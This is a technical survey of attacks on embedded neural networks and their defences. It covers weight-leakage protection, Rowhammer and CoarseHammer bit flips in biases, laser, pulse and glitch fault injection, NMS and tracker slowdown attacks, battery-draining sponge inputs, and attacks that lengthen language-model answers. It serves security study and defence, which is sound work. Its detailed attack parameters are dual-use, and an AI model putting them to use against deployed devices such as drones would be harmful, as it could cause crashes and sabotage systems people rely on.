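On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, switching between two versions reduced the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because the defence hides weights and that layer's emissions depend mostly on the input image. With eight very different versions, the highest score fell to 42 for the first layer and slightly above 4.5 for the second.

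Those last two scores make the protection look stronger than it is. The eight-version test used only 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the first comparison, and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. The unprotected layers would have scored about 140 and 69 with 20,000 traces, and the protected second layer would score about 10 with 100,000, clearly above the limit. BarraCUDA needed up to 3 million traces on the Orin Nano, so an attacker may collect far more than either test did.

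The paper also describes security as improving quadratically while the cost rises linearly with the number of versions. Its own formula doesn't support this for extra versions:

t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

Here V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between their weights, and K, A and B are constants for the device. Going from two versions to eight raises (V − 1)/V only from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers the limit on the score by at most a quarter. Making the versions more different has a much larger effect. In the experiments, adding versions without strengthening the extra term in the loss reduced d, which cancelled part of the benefit.

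The table gives the costs. In EfficientNet, the defence covered only the first two layers.

| Network | Versions | Accuracy | Time per inference | Model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 96.6% → 97.2% | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 0.49 → 1.11 MB |
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 96.6% → 96.1% | 2.2 → 11.3 ms | 0.49 → 2.10 MB |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2 | 72.4% → 71.9% | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 1.13 → 2.33 MB |
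| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S | 3 | 87.4% → 87.1% | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 5.46 → 5.69 MB |

These figures are for the weaker settings, not the one that almost reached 4.5. Size and time depend on the number of versions, so for the stronger setting they are probably about the same as in the eight-version row. Kurian and colleagues report that the stronger setting changes accuracy by less than 1%.

The defence was judged only by leakage scores. Trying to recover weights from a protected chip would be a more convincing test. If the device picks one of eight versions at random, the correlation for any one of them falls to roughly an eighth, and the attacker needs about 64 times as many traces. That is a substantial obstacle if the original attack took ten days of recording, but a small one if it took a few minutes. The attacker doesn't need all eight versions, because any combination makes a working network.

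For EfficientNet, the defence reduced the highest scores in the two protected layers by 71% and 49%. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 62 centimetres while the protected network processed a frame, compared with 20 centimetres without the defence.

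## Can a few flipped bits in memory disable a network?

A few flipped bits can disable a network if they land in its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums. In tests published in November 2026, 24 or fewer flips typically reduced image classifiers and language models to guessing. A full attack of this kind needed only software, but it ran on a desktop computer. The published attacks on microcontrollers need equipment next to the chip, and some need a laser and an opened chip package.

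### Why the position of a bit matters

With a scale of 0.02, a device stores the weight 0.38 as the 8-bit integer 19, or 00010011 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 18 and changes the weight by 0.02. The first bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −109 and changes the weight by 2.56, to −2.18. No single flip can change a weight stored this way by more than that, and the layer then multiplies the change by an input that is often small or zero.

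Biases are more exposed because devices usually store them in 32 bits. With a bias scale of 0.001, flipping bit 20 (counting from 0) changes the bias by

2²⁰ × 0.001 ≈ 1,049

Suppose the layer's outputs run from 0 to 6. A convolution adds the same bias at every position in the image, so the flip sets the whole channel (the outputs of one filter) to 6, or to 0 if it lowered the bias, whatever image the camera captures. The attacker doesn't need to hit bit 20 exactly, because flipping any of the top 19 bits changes this bias by more than 6.

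Random errors rarely land in a bias, because weights hold most of a network's bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examines six networks that classify images or spoken commands. Their 8-bit weights held 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits, and up to 64 random flips barely changed the median accuracy of five of the networks. The sixth, DS-CNN, recognises spoken commands with only 22,600 weights and biases, and stores 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit numbers. Random flips reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing in 33.4% of runs. A network small enough for a microcontroller can therefore be more vulnerable to random errors than a large one.

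Position also matters when the damage is much heavier. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired one electromagnetic pulse at a 4 MB memory chip that held part of a network's weights. The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million. The researchers then ran the damaged networks on a desktop graphics card. An 8-bit ResNet-50, normally 75.2% accurate, scored 49.1% with damage in its last layers and 0.15% with damage in its first. An 8-bit VGG-11 kept its normal accuracy of 68% with damage in its middle layers but dropped to 0.15% with damage in its first. The accuracy of around 70% given in the paper's abstract applies only to damage in the middle layers.

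Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in almost all the networks with floating-point weights. A floating-point number has an exponent that sets its size, and flipping a bit in the exponent can change a weight from about 1 to around 10^38. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became invalid numbers, and any sum that includes an invalid number is also invalid.

### How reading memory can change it

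A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it at regular intervals. Reading one row repeatedly makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a weak cell there can lose its bit before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, is a security problem because an ordinary program can use it to change memory that the processor doesn't let it write to.

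The weak cells are in fixed places that differ from one memory module to the next. Abumandour and colleagues cite tests of 40 modules in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. An attacker has to find the weak cells first, then get the operating system to store the victim's data in them.

### Searching for the worst bits

In 2019 Hong and colleagues found that flipping one well-chosen bit in a floating-point network could destroy over 90% of its accuracy. Even an attacker who couldn't see where the flips landed damaged one such network, because many of its weights had an exponent bit that could cause severe damage if flipped. Quantizing the network to 8 bits left no such weights. Researchers came to regard quantization as protection against random flips.

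The Bit-Flip Attack, from the same year, showed that chosen flips could still ruin a quantized network. It resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the attacker changes the weights and leaves the images alone. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, write the aim as finding altered weights W′ that maximise

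Σ L(f(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ), with at most S bits different from the original weights W

Here L is the loss, xᵢ and yᵢ are test images and their correct labels, and S is the number of bits the attacker may flip. The attack uses the gradient to rank the bits, tries the most promising ones, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats. According to Breier and colleagues, about 13 flips were enough to make a network misclassify nearly everything.

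That work simulated the flips, while DeepHammer (2020) caused them in real memory with Rowhammer. Both attacks require the network's structure, all its weights and some test data. A later attack, B3FA (2024), works without test data and with only part of the weights.

Finding the worst bits doesn't help unless the attacker can flip them. Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance of flipping r exact bits as about

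(m × p / r)^r

where m is the number of memory pages that the attacker has searched for weak cells, and p is the probability that any given cell is weak. Searching 1 GB covers about 262,000 pages. On very resistant memory, with one weak cell in 100 million, the chance is 0.26% for one exact bit and practically zero for 28, the average number the Bit-Flip Attack needed on one small network. The formula is too pessimistic for DeepHammer, which searches only among the bits it can flip.

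### Accepting any bit in a bias

Abumandour and colleagues designed CoarseHammer, an attack that targets the small groups of numbers a quantized network keeps in high precision and can use a flip in any of their bits. These numbers are the biases in image networks and, in language models, mainly the normalization weights, which rescale the values between layers. The attacker needs to know the network's structure, which tools such as NeuroScope can recover, but doesn't need its weights or test data.

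If a memory page holds t target bits on average, and the attacker has m/C candidate locations for each of C target pages, the chance of landing at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × t)

The number of pages C cancels out because more target pages mean fewer candidates for each. On the same resistant memory, the chance was at least 94.8% for all six image and speech networks. The 94.8% figure corresponds to about 1,130 target bits per page, or 35 biases.

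One flip is often not enough, so the researchers also measured how many it takes. They first assumed that every bit the attack selects flips, which they call ideal placement. In at least 89.8% of runs, CoarseHammer needed no more than 32 flips to reduce the six smaller networks to chance accuracy, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. It did the same to four language models in at least 81.5% of runs, with a limit of 64 flips. The median successful run needed 14 flips on ResNet50 and 24 on the most resistant language model. On four of the smaller networks it needed two to four, whereas the Bit-Flip Attack, with full knowledge of the weights, needed 6 to 19.

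Flipping a bit in a typical set of biases changed the network's scores about 8 to 110 times as much as flipping one in a typical set of 8-bit weights, or 65 to 12,000 times as much when the changes are squared. In ResNet18, a typical bias flip altered 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 points, while a typical weight flip altered 1% of them and did not lower accuracy.

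Retraining the network doesn't remove the weakness, because the biases keep their size and format. The researchers retrained the six smaller networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 partly recovered between flips, but their average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16.4% and 24.6%, respectively. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits didn't help either, because the biases stayed at 32 bits.

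In simulated memory, CoarseHammer reduced every network to chance accuracy more often than the Bit-Flip Attack, DeepHammer and B3FA did. With one weak cell in 100 million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while the other three never succeeded. This strict definition of success somewhat favours CoarseHammer. If losing a tenth of the accuracy counts as success, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and memory.

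### The test on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues then ran the whole attack on a computer with an Intel Coffee Lake processor and current software. They bypassed the memory's built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacking program had no special privileges and no access to the model file. The table gives the median results when the attacker had prepared 16 pages of weak memory.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Chance accuracy | After the attack |
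| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet8 (photographs) | 78.0% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| ResNet18 (photographs) | 95.9% | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| ResNet50 (photographs) | 96.1% | 11.2% | 21.6% |
| MobileNetV1 (person detection) | 85.4% | 50% | 52.8% |
| DS-CNN (spoken commands) | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Four language models | 56.5–63.3% | 25% | 25.0% |

The researchers list no result on this machine for DenseNet121, the sixth of the smaller networks. The attack crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs on the smaller networks and never on the language models, so an operator would usually see a program still running and giving wrong answers.

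Small networks were harder to hit because their biases fill only a small part of a page. With four prepared pages instead of 16, fewer than half of the attempts on ResNet8 and DS-CNN flipped a bit in the network.

### What carries over to smaller devices

Abumandour and colleagues did not test a Jetson-class board, and their results transfer only partly to one. Wide biases are vulnerable because of their number format, so the weakness should appear wherever the software uses that format. TensorFlow Lite stores biases as 32-bit integers, and PyTorch stores them as floating-point numbers. Jetson boards also keep networks in DRAM, and other researchers have used Rowhammer on phones and embedded systems. But a Jetson has a different type of memory from the Intel computer, and a program such as TensorRT may arrange the network differently, so an attacker would have to redo the steps that find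 weak cells and place the victim's data on them.

The attacker must also already have a program running on the device. On a drone whose onboard computer runs only the manufacturer's software, an attacker with such access might be able to send false commands directly to the flight controller. CoarseHammer is a more realistic threat to a device that runs programs from several companies, such as a roadside computer that analyses video for different customers.

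Rowhammer depends on the leaky cells of DRAM. A typical microcontroller has only flash and a different type of RAM (SRAM), so an attacker has to disturb the chip physically instead. On the software side, NNoM, an open-source library used in several of the experiments below, can store biases in 8 bits, which limits how far one flip can move them but increases rounding error.

### Disturbing a chip from outside

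*DeepLaser* (2018), an early study of such attacks on neural networks, ranks the methods by precision. It describes changes to the supply voltage or clock signal as the most basic. An electromagnetic pulse can target a particular area of the chip, and a laser can flip a single bit.

Dumont and colleagues used a laser on weights stored in flash memory. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues disrupted the program that runs the network (*Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, 2023). Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues changed single bytes of data (*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, 2026). Their paper also reviews earlier work, including the clock attack in the table.

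| Method | Equipment and access | Chip | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser | Infrared laser bench; packaging milled away | Cortex-M3 microcontroller | Five altered bits cut a tiny flower classifier from 96% to 30% accuracy |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Pulse generator and fine probe close to the chip | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | One skipped instruction could cut a clothing classifier to about 10%, the level of guessing |
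| Voltage drop | Glitching tool wired to the power supply | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | One changed byte activated a backdoor planted earlier |
| Clock glitch | Control of the clock signal | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Every input received the first category |

The laser attack builds on *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (Colombier, Menu and colleagues, 2018). The light makes the chip read a 0 as a 1, but the stored bit doesn't change, so Dumont and colleagues had to fire the laser during every inference, each time the chip loaded a weight. One laser spot could reach only a quarter of the weights. If the laser targets the top bit of a weight, the chip reads 19 as −109, but negative weights are unaffected because their top bit is already 1.

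Their classifier had four neurons in its hidden layer and chose among three kinds of iris, so 30% is about what guessing would give. They present the work as a worst-case security test, with full knowledge of the network. A thief with a laser bench has little reason to make a stolen camera misclassify things, but the same faults could help the thief copy the network. If forcing a bit to 1 changes nothing, that suggests the bit was already 1.

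Hommes and colleagues changed one byte in an image or in a layer's output. This did not affect the accuracy of normal networks, which is more evidence that a small random error does little harm. On networks with a planted backdoor, every fault that changed the right byte produced the category the attacker wanted. Electromagnetic pulses changed that byte in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts and voltage drops in 32.2% to 100%, depending on the network and the operation. In a test aimed at a single instruction, 13% of the pulses changed the byte, and the first success took a median of six attempts.

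These rates came from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers had changed the program to send a signal at the start of the operation they wanted to disturb. Without that signal, an attacker would have to work out the timing from the chip's power use or emissions. The voltage tests also used a board made for such experiments, whereas a commercial product may have capacitors that smooth out sudden voltage drops.

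### Making the program skip a step

An attacker can also disrupt the code that uses the weights, without changing the weights themselves. A convolution runs a loop that applies one filter after another. Gaine and colleagues made the processor skip the instruction that returns to the start of the loop, so it never applied the remaining filters.

The damage depended on when the loop was stopped. Stopping it at the first of 32 filters reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Stopping it at the 17th still gave an accuracy of 75% to 82% in simulation, compared with 77% to 88% for the undisturbed network. This was probably because the early filters had captured most of the useful detail. The electromagnetic tests closely matched the simulation, except at two points in the loop where the pulses crashed the board. The probe had to be over an area of 0.2 by 0.1 millimetres, about one eight-hundredth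 of the chip's surface.

The clock attack in the table targets softmax, a final step that turns scores into probabilities. The glitch ends softmax's loop after the first category, leaving all the others at zero. Softmax doesn't change which score is highest, so a device that only needs the top category can leave it out. An attacker can still target the comparison that picks the highest score. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) did this on a programmable chip with a single clock glitch, and they describe the result as targeted misclassification. Hommes and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses which correct category the chip skips, but not which wrong one it returns.

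Rowhammer can also alter code. FrameFlip (2024) flips a bit in a mathematics library that the network shares with other programs, so the attacker does not need to know the weights. However, the attacker must flip one exact bit, and a stray flip in a shared library can crash unrelated programs and alert the operator.

### Errors that last until a restart

A fault in an accelerator can ruin many consecutive answers. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed the casing of a USB accelerator and fired single electromagnetic pulses at its chip. They used a commercial pulse generator and a positioning stage made from a 3D printer. The table shows the results at one sensitive spot, with 256 trials per row.

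| Network | Timing of the pulse | No change | Small error | Collapse until reload | Device failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
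| VGG-11 | While idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

After a collapse, accuracy was below 5%, but the accelerator kept returning answers without an error message. Reloading the network fixed the problem every time. The idle trials show that checking a network only when it loads isn't enough, because a pulse can corrupt it afterwards.

The researchers tested only one accelerator, and they had already searched it for sensitive spots in about 16,000 trials. An attacker with another unit would probably have to repeat at least part of that search. The researchers also did not run an equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes, although such frequent collapses are unlikely to be a coincidence.

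### Error-correcting memory and checksums

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and correct errors. The usual scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one flipped bit per group or detect two. It should repair most isolated flips, but other researchers have produced Rowhammer errors on such memory, and Abumandour and colleagues did not test CoarseHammer against it. A variant for neural networks avoids the extra memory by placing the check bits inside the 8-bit weights, but it leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected.

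A checksum is a short number calculated from stored data, and recalculating it reveals changes. RADAR, a checksum system for neural networks, detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 and required about 1% more computing and 5.6 KB of memory, according to Breier and colleagues. But its designers built it to catch attacks that search for the most damaging weights, so it guards the top bits of 8-bit weights, which CoarseHammer doesn't touch. HASHTAG, which uses cryptographic hashes, has the same gap because it checks the layers that such a search would choose.

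Adding the biases to the check would take little extra computation. The figures for DS-CNN imply that its 32-bit values take up about 2.4 KB. A 64 MHz microcontroller could probably compute a 32-bit checksum over them in under a millisecond, and the checksum would miss random damage only about once in four billion cases. If it detected damage, the device could restore the biases from a protected copy. None of these studies tested this defence against CoarseHammer, though doing so would be simple.

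A checksum can only find an error that is still in memory when the check runs. It could miss the laser attack, where the stored weight never changes, and it can't detect a skipped instruction. It also requires access to the stored network, and Intel's software for the Neural Compute Stick 2 doesn't let the host computer read the weights back.

### Limits on values and a second network

Range restriction clips a layer's outputs to the largest values seen in normal use. Abumandour and colleagues tested one such system, Ranger, which didn't lower CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six networks. An 8-bit network already clips its outputs, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were identical to the existing ones. A channel stuck at its maximum is within the limits, so clipping doesn't change it. Stricter limits for every channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%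 but left it at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks. Range limits make more sense for floating-point networks, where one bad weight can produce an enormous value.

DeepDyve runs a smaller network beside the main one and repeats the main calculation when the two disagree. In the test, the smaller network was half the size of the main one, which means about 50% more memory and, if computing time grows with size, at least 50% more computing. The two networks disagreed on 9% of inputs in normal operation, and each disagreement meant repeating the main calculation.

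After 20 flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged over 96% of inputs but couldn't restore the right answers, because it repeated the calculation with the same damaged biases. The alarms could still be useful. The two networks would normally disagree on about two frames in 20, but after the attack they would disagree on about 19. A device that reloaded both networks from storage after such a jump should recover, unless the attacker could repeat the flips straight away.

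Kučerák and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which the device occasionally classifies a stored image with a known answer. In 10 of the 22 collapses they examined in detail, the damaged network still agreed with the healthy one on about 23% of images. In the other 12, it gave every image the same category. A single reference image would therefore miss about 10% of collapses, and three would miss about 0.6% if their errors were independent. On a drone that processes 30 frames per second, testing three images every second would take 10% of the computing time, but the drone could still act on wrong answers for up to a second. Small errors are much harder to catch this way, and the researchers recommend two or more accelerators where such errors matter.

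### Repeating the vulnerable step

For brief faults, the program can do the same work twice and compare the results. Hommes and colleagues protected the function that copies image data by using the identity

x = (x + r) − r

The program reads each byte twice, each time with a new random number r, and raises an alarm if the results differ. It then reads back the copy to check that it stored the right value. In 500 attacks with one pulse each, the check caught 21.4% and none succeeded. The true success rate is therefore probably below 0.6%, compared with 34.3% for pulses aimed at the unprotected function.

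Two well-timed faults could still produce matching errors. The protection also covers only the copying, which is a small part of inference. Repeating every multiplication in the same way would roughly double the computing time.

A check with much less overhead counts how many times a loop ran. This would catch the softmax attack and the interrupted convolution, as long as the attacker didn't also disrupt the check. Another proposed check tests whether the softmax probabilities add up to one. It would miss the clock attack described above, because that attack gives the first category a probability of one and all the others zero.

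## Can an attacker exhaust the battery or make the network answer too late?

Altered images can make some detectors and trackers many times slower on Jetson boards, enough to matter to a fast drone. But most of the evidence comes from digital changes to the image, and many newer detectors do the same amount of work for every frame. Draining the battery through the neural network is a minor threat to a drone, because its motors use most of the energy, but a more serious one to a small sensor that sleeps most of the time.

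### When a correct answer is useless

Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres per second captures an image of a tree 12 metres ahead and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so inference must finish within the first 2 metres, or 200 milliseconds. If inference takes 100 milliseconds, the drone travels 1 metre before braking and stops 1 metre short of the tree. If it takes 500 milliseconds, the drone travels 5 metres before braking and hits the tree at about 5.5 metres per second, even though the network recognised the tree correctly.

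In this example, an attack that slows inference from 20 to 100 milliseconds does no damage, but one that slows it from 150 to 250 milliseconds causes a crash because the answer arrives after the deadline. Judging how harmful a slowdown is therefore requires knowing the deadline as well as the size of the slowdown.

### Inputs that cancel a saving

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, reports that these inputs often raised the energy use and delay of language models about 30-fold. One increased a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the increase came from longer text.

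Image classifiers have a different weakness. Many of the values they compute are zero, and some accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can try to reduce this saving with an image that produces fewer zeros. If the share of zeros falls from 60% to 30%, the chip does 70% of the multiplications instead of 40%, or 1.75 times as many. However, a later study measured at most about 3% more energy use on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

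Other networks save time by stopping early when a prediction has high confidence. The DeepSloth attack alters images to keep confidence low, so the network runs to the end. In one test, a small device processed easy inputs itself and sent the rest to the cloud. DeepSloth forced at least 96% of inputs to the cloud and raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. A designer can prepare for this by making sure the device meets its deadline even when the network never stops early.

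Most small image classifiers on microcontrollers run every layer for every image, and the chip performs every multiplication. They do the same work for a blank wall as for a crowded street, so an attacker can't slow them much by altering the image.

### Thousands of false boxes

A detector such as YOLOv5 proposes thousands of boxes, many of them around the same object. Software discards the boxes with low confidence, then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which compares the rest in pairs and removes the weaker box when two overlap heavily. For n boxes, NMS compares up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 378 pairs for 28 boxes and about 288 million for 24,000.

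Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, altered images so that the detector produced more than 20,000 false boxes in most cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, repeated the attack on other boards and on the newer YOLOv8s. Both groups changed the images digitally and had full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the time per image.

| Detector and study | Board | Normal | Under attack | Extra distance at 10 m/s |
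| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5s, Chen and colleagues | Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 2.1 m |
| YOLOv5s, Wang and colleagues | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 3.9 m |
| YOLOv5s, Wang and colleagues | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 0.7 m |
| YOLOv8s, Wang and colleagues | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 4 cm |
| YOLOv8s, Wang and colleagues | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 4 cm |

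YOLOv8s proposes about a third as many boxes as YOLOv5s, and so about a ninth as many pairs of boxes. The added delay differs by more than this ratio explains, so the attack probably also raised a smaller share of YOLOv8s's boxes above the confidence threshold.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, a retest by Monteuuis and colleagues, calls such attacks "just fantasy" in their current form. The researchers tried four published attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that an attack designed for one version or size of the model failed on others. They also concluded that the delays stay within what a vehicle can tolerate. According to Gu and colleagues, this conclusion rests partly on a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial boxes and judged that no attack could exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if NMS ran on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues measured 418.5 milliseconds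 on the Xavier NX, well above the low end of that range, so the conclusion seems too broad for older boards. On the Orin NX, even the slower result stayed under 100 milliseconds.

### From the detector to the tracker

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR don't need NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked all three on a Jetson AGX Orin, and the detectors' running time changed by no more than 1%. Instead, the attack slowed the tracker that runs after the detector and follows many objects at once. This tracker compares each new detection with each object it is already following, so 40 detections and 50 objects require 2,000 comparisons. It also keeps false objects for several frames, so the work can build up. The trackers that the patterned umbrella fooled follow only one object and don't have this weakness.

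The researchers made one digital pattern for each detector and added it to every frame of recorded driving video. When the pattern changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 levels, the detector and a common tracker, ByteTrack, took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and never missed a 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, which a person could probably see, processing with ByteTrack took up to 6.9 times as long and up to 62% of frames were late. Another tracker, OC-SORT, became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. Even then, about 99% of frames took at most 109 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for the drone approaching the tree.

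SlowTrack, an attack from 2024, calculates new changes for almost every frame and does more damage. In tests for *TrackShield* (2026), a defence against it, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracked objects on the same type of board from about 21 to 1,678. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds, a factor of 43, but the whole process became only about 4.5 times slower. The two figures are related by

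overall slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

where A is the slowdown of one step and f is the share of the total time that the step normally takes. Here f was only about 8%.

### Projected light and simulated crashes

In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues used a projector to cover roads, cars and buildings with patterns that a detector mistakes for objects. The patterns increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% in simulated tests, and the longest delay in real-world tests was 8.1 seconds. In a driving simulator, delays of 0.27 seconds or more caused collisions. Monteuuis and colleagues did not retest this attack, so the strongest result for a physical attack has not been independently checked.

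A projected pattern has to be bright enough to show up against any daylight, and it has to land on something the camera can see. So a drone flying low over a street at night would be more vulnerable than one looking down at a sunny field. In other simulations, SlowTrack made a car crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. None of the 13 attacks on cameras and other sensors that Gu and colleagues compare was tested on a flying drone.

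### Language models that keep writing

A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens and runs again for each one until it produces a stop marker. Attackers can alter an input image so that the model produces this marker later. Verbose Images, which used full knowledge of the model, made answers about eight times as long. VLMInferSlow, a black-box attack that had no access to the model's internals, made them at most 2.3 times as long.

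Long answers are especially slow and energy-intensive on small hardware. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that a model's average power varied by less than 5% across different images and questions, while each output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. The length of the answer therefore largely determines both the delay and the energy used. If a drone's model writes 10 tokens per second, a normal 20-token answer takes 2 seconds and one eight times as long takes 16. A hovering drone would only lose time, but one moving at 10 metres per second would travel 160 metres before the longer answer was complete.

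Repeated long answers could also delay later ones by heating the device. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5 running such a model on its main processor got so hot in sustained use that it slowed itself down, although the researchers did not test an attack.

### How much energy is at stake

A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery that flies for 25 minutes uses 240 watts on average, nearly all of it in the motors. If an attack raised the onboard computer's power from 10 to 25 watts for the whole flight, the drone would land about a minute and a half early. Such a large increase is unlikely, because a computer that processes video continuously is already busy. Slowing its network mostly reduces the number of answers it produces rather than increasing its power use. Delays can do far more harm than the lost flight time, since a single late answer near a tree can cause a crash.

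A sleeping sensor has a very different energy budget. Suppose it uses 10 milliwatts while computing and 0.01 milliwatts while asleep, and wakes once a minute for half a second. Its average power is

0.01 + 10 × 0.5/60 ≈ 0.093 milliwatts

so a 675 milliwatt-hour coin cell would last about ten months. If someone kept the sensor awake, for example by moving constantly in front of its motion detector, the cell would be empty in less than three days. This attack works on any network, including one that does the same work for every input. Radio traffic can also keep a sensor awake.

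Making each inference use more energy has a smaller effect. SkipSponge, an attack that alters a network's stored biases, raised energy use by at most 13.1%, which would shorten the life of this cell by about a month. Tampering with the training can raise energy use more. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), such attacks on networks for wearable sensors raised it about fourfold, which would drain the cell in less than three months. Pruning, which removes less important weights, cut the increase to about 1.3-fold but also reduced accuracy.

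The sensor could limit how often it wakes, but an intruder could then use up the allowance and walk past unnoticed.

### Limiting the number of boxes and objects

A cap on the number of boxes speeds up a slow step only if the software applies it before that step. In the retest of NMS attacks, lowering the maximum number of final boxes from 300 to 10 cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the software applies this limit after NMS has compared every pair of boxes. The cap gives the tracker less work, but it discards real objects whenever a scene contains more than ten.

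Capping the number of boxes at 1,000 before NMS would reduce the number of box pairs from 288 million to about 500,000. The software would keep the boxes with the highest confidence, so false boxes could push out real ones. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have not yet measured how much time such a cap saves under attack.

TrackFlood tested caps between the detector and the tracker against the weaker, 8-level attack. The table shows each cap's drawbacks on ordinary video.

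| Detector | Maximum detections per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Time under attack, compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR | No cap | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | No cap | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

The strictest cap on RT-DETR discards 58% of ordinary detections to remove an 8% delay that caused no missed deadlines. That loss outweighs the benefit. Testing caps against the stronger attack would better show whether they are worthwhile.

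TrackShield sets its caps just above the object counts seen in normal video and deletes suspicious objects when the count jumps. Against SlowTrack, it reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. It adds about 1 millisecond per frame. On ordinary video, a cautious setting lowered the tracking score by about one point, but the most aggressive one lowered it from 57.2 to 14.7. TrackShield also doesn't correct the tracker's output, and SlowTrack alone cuts the score to 1.1, so the drone would get answers on time but they would be unreliable.

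Wang and colleagues retrained the detector to ignore false objects, which adds no work during flight. Under attack, the retrained YOLOv5s took 19.9 milliseconds on the Orin NX instead of 87.7. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 73.3% to 68.9% for a set of everyday photographs, the result the researchers emphasise, and from 50.7% to 34.6% for street scenes.

Limiting a language model's output tokens directly limits its work. At 10 tokens per second, a 30-token limit ends the output within about 3 seconds of the first token, whether or not the answer is complete. If the model has to state its decision first, the cut-off removes only the explanation.

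### Limiting the time

A watchdog timer restarts a device if its program stops reporting on time. This helps when a hardware fault has frozen the program, but restarting a Jetson takes far longer than processing a slow frame, and the pattern may still be in view afterwards. Cancelling only the slow frame is quicker, but the drone gets no answer for that frame, and a pattern that stays in view could leave it with no answers at all. Chen and colleagues add that some detectors process images in batches and skip the rest of the batch when time runs out, so one altered image can make the detector skip several ordinary ones.

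Load shedding means dropping some of the work to keep up with the rest. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames per second and an attack slows the network to 230 milliseconds per frame. If the frames wait in a queue, after two seconds the network has finished only eight of them, and its latest answer is for a frame captured more than 1.7 seconds earlier. If the software always takes the newest frame and drops the others, no frame is more than about 0.26 seconds old when its answer arrives. However, the software then skips about six of every seven frames, so the drone could miss something that appears only briefly.

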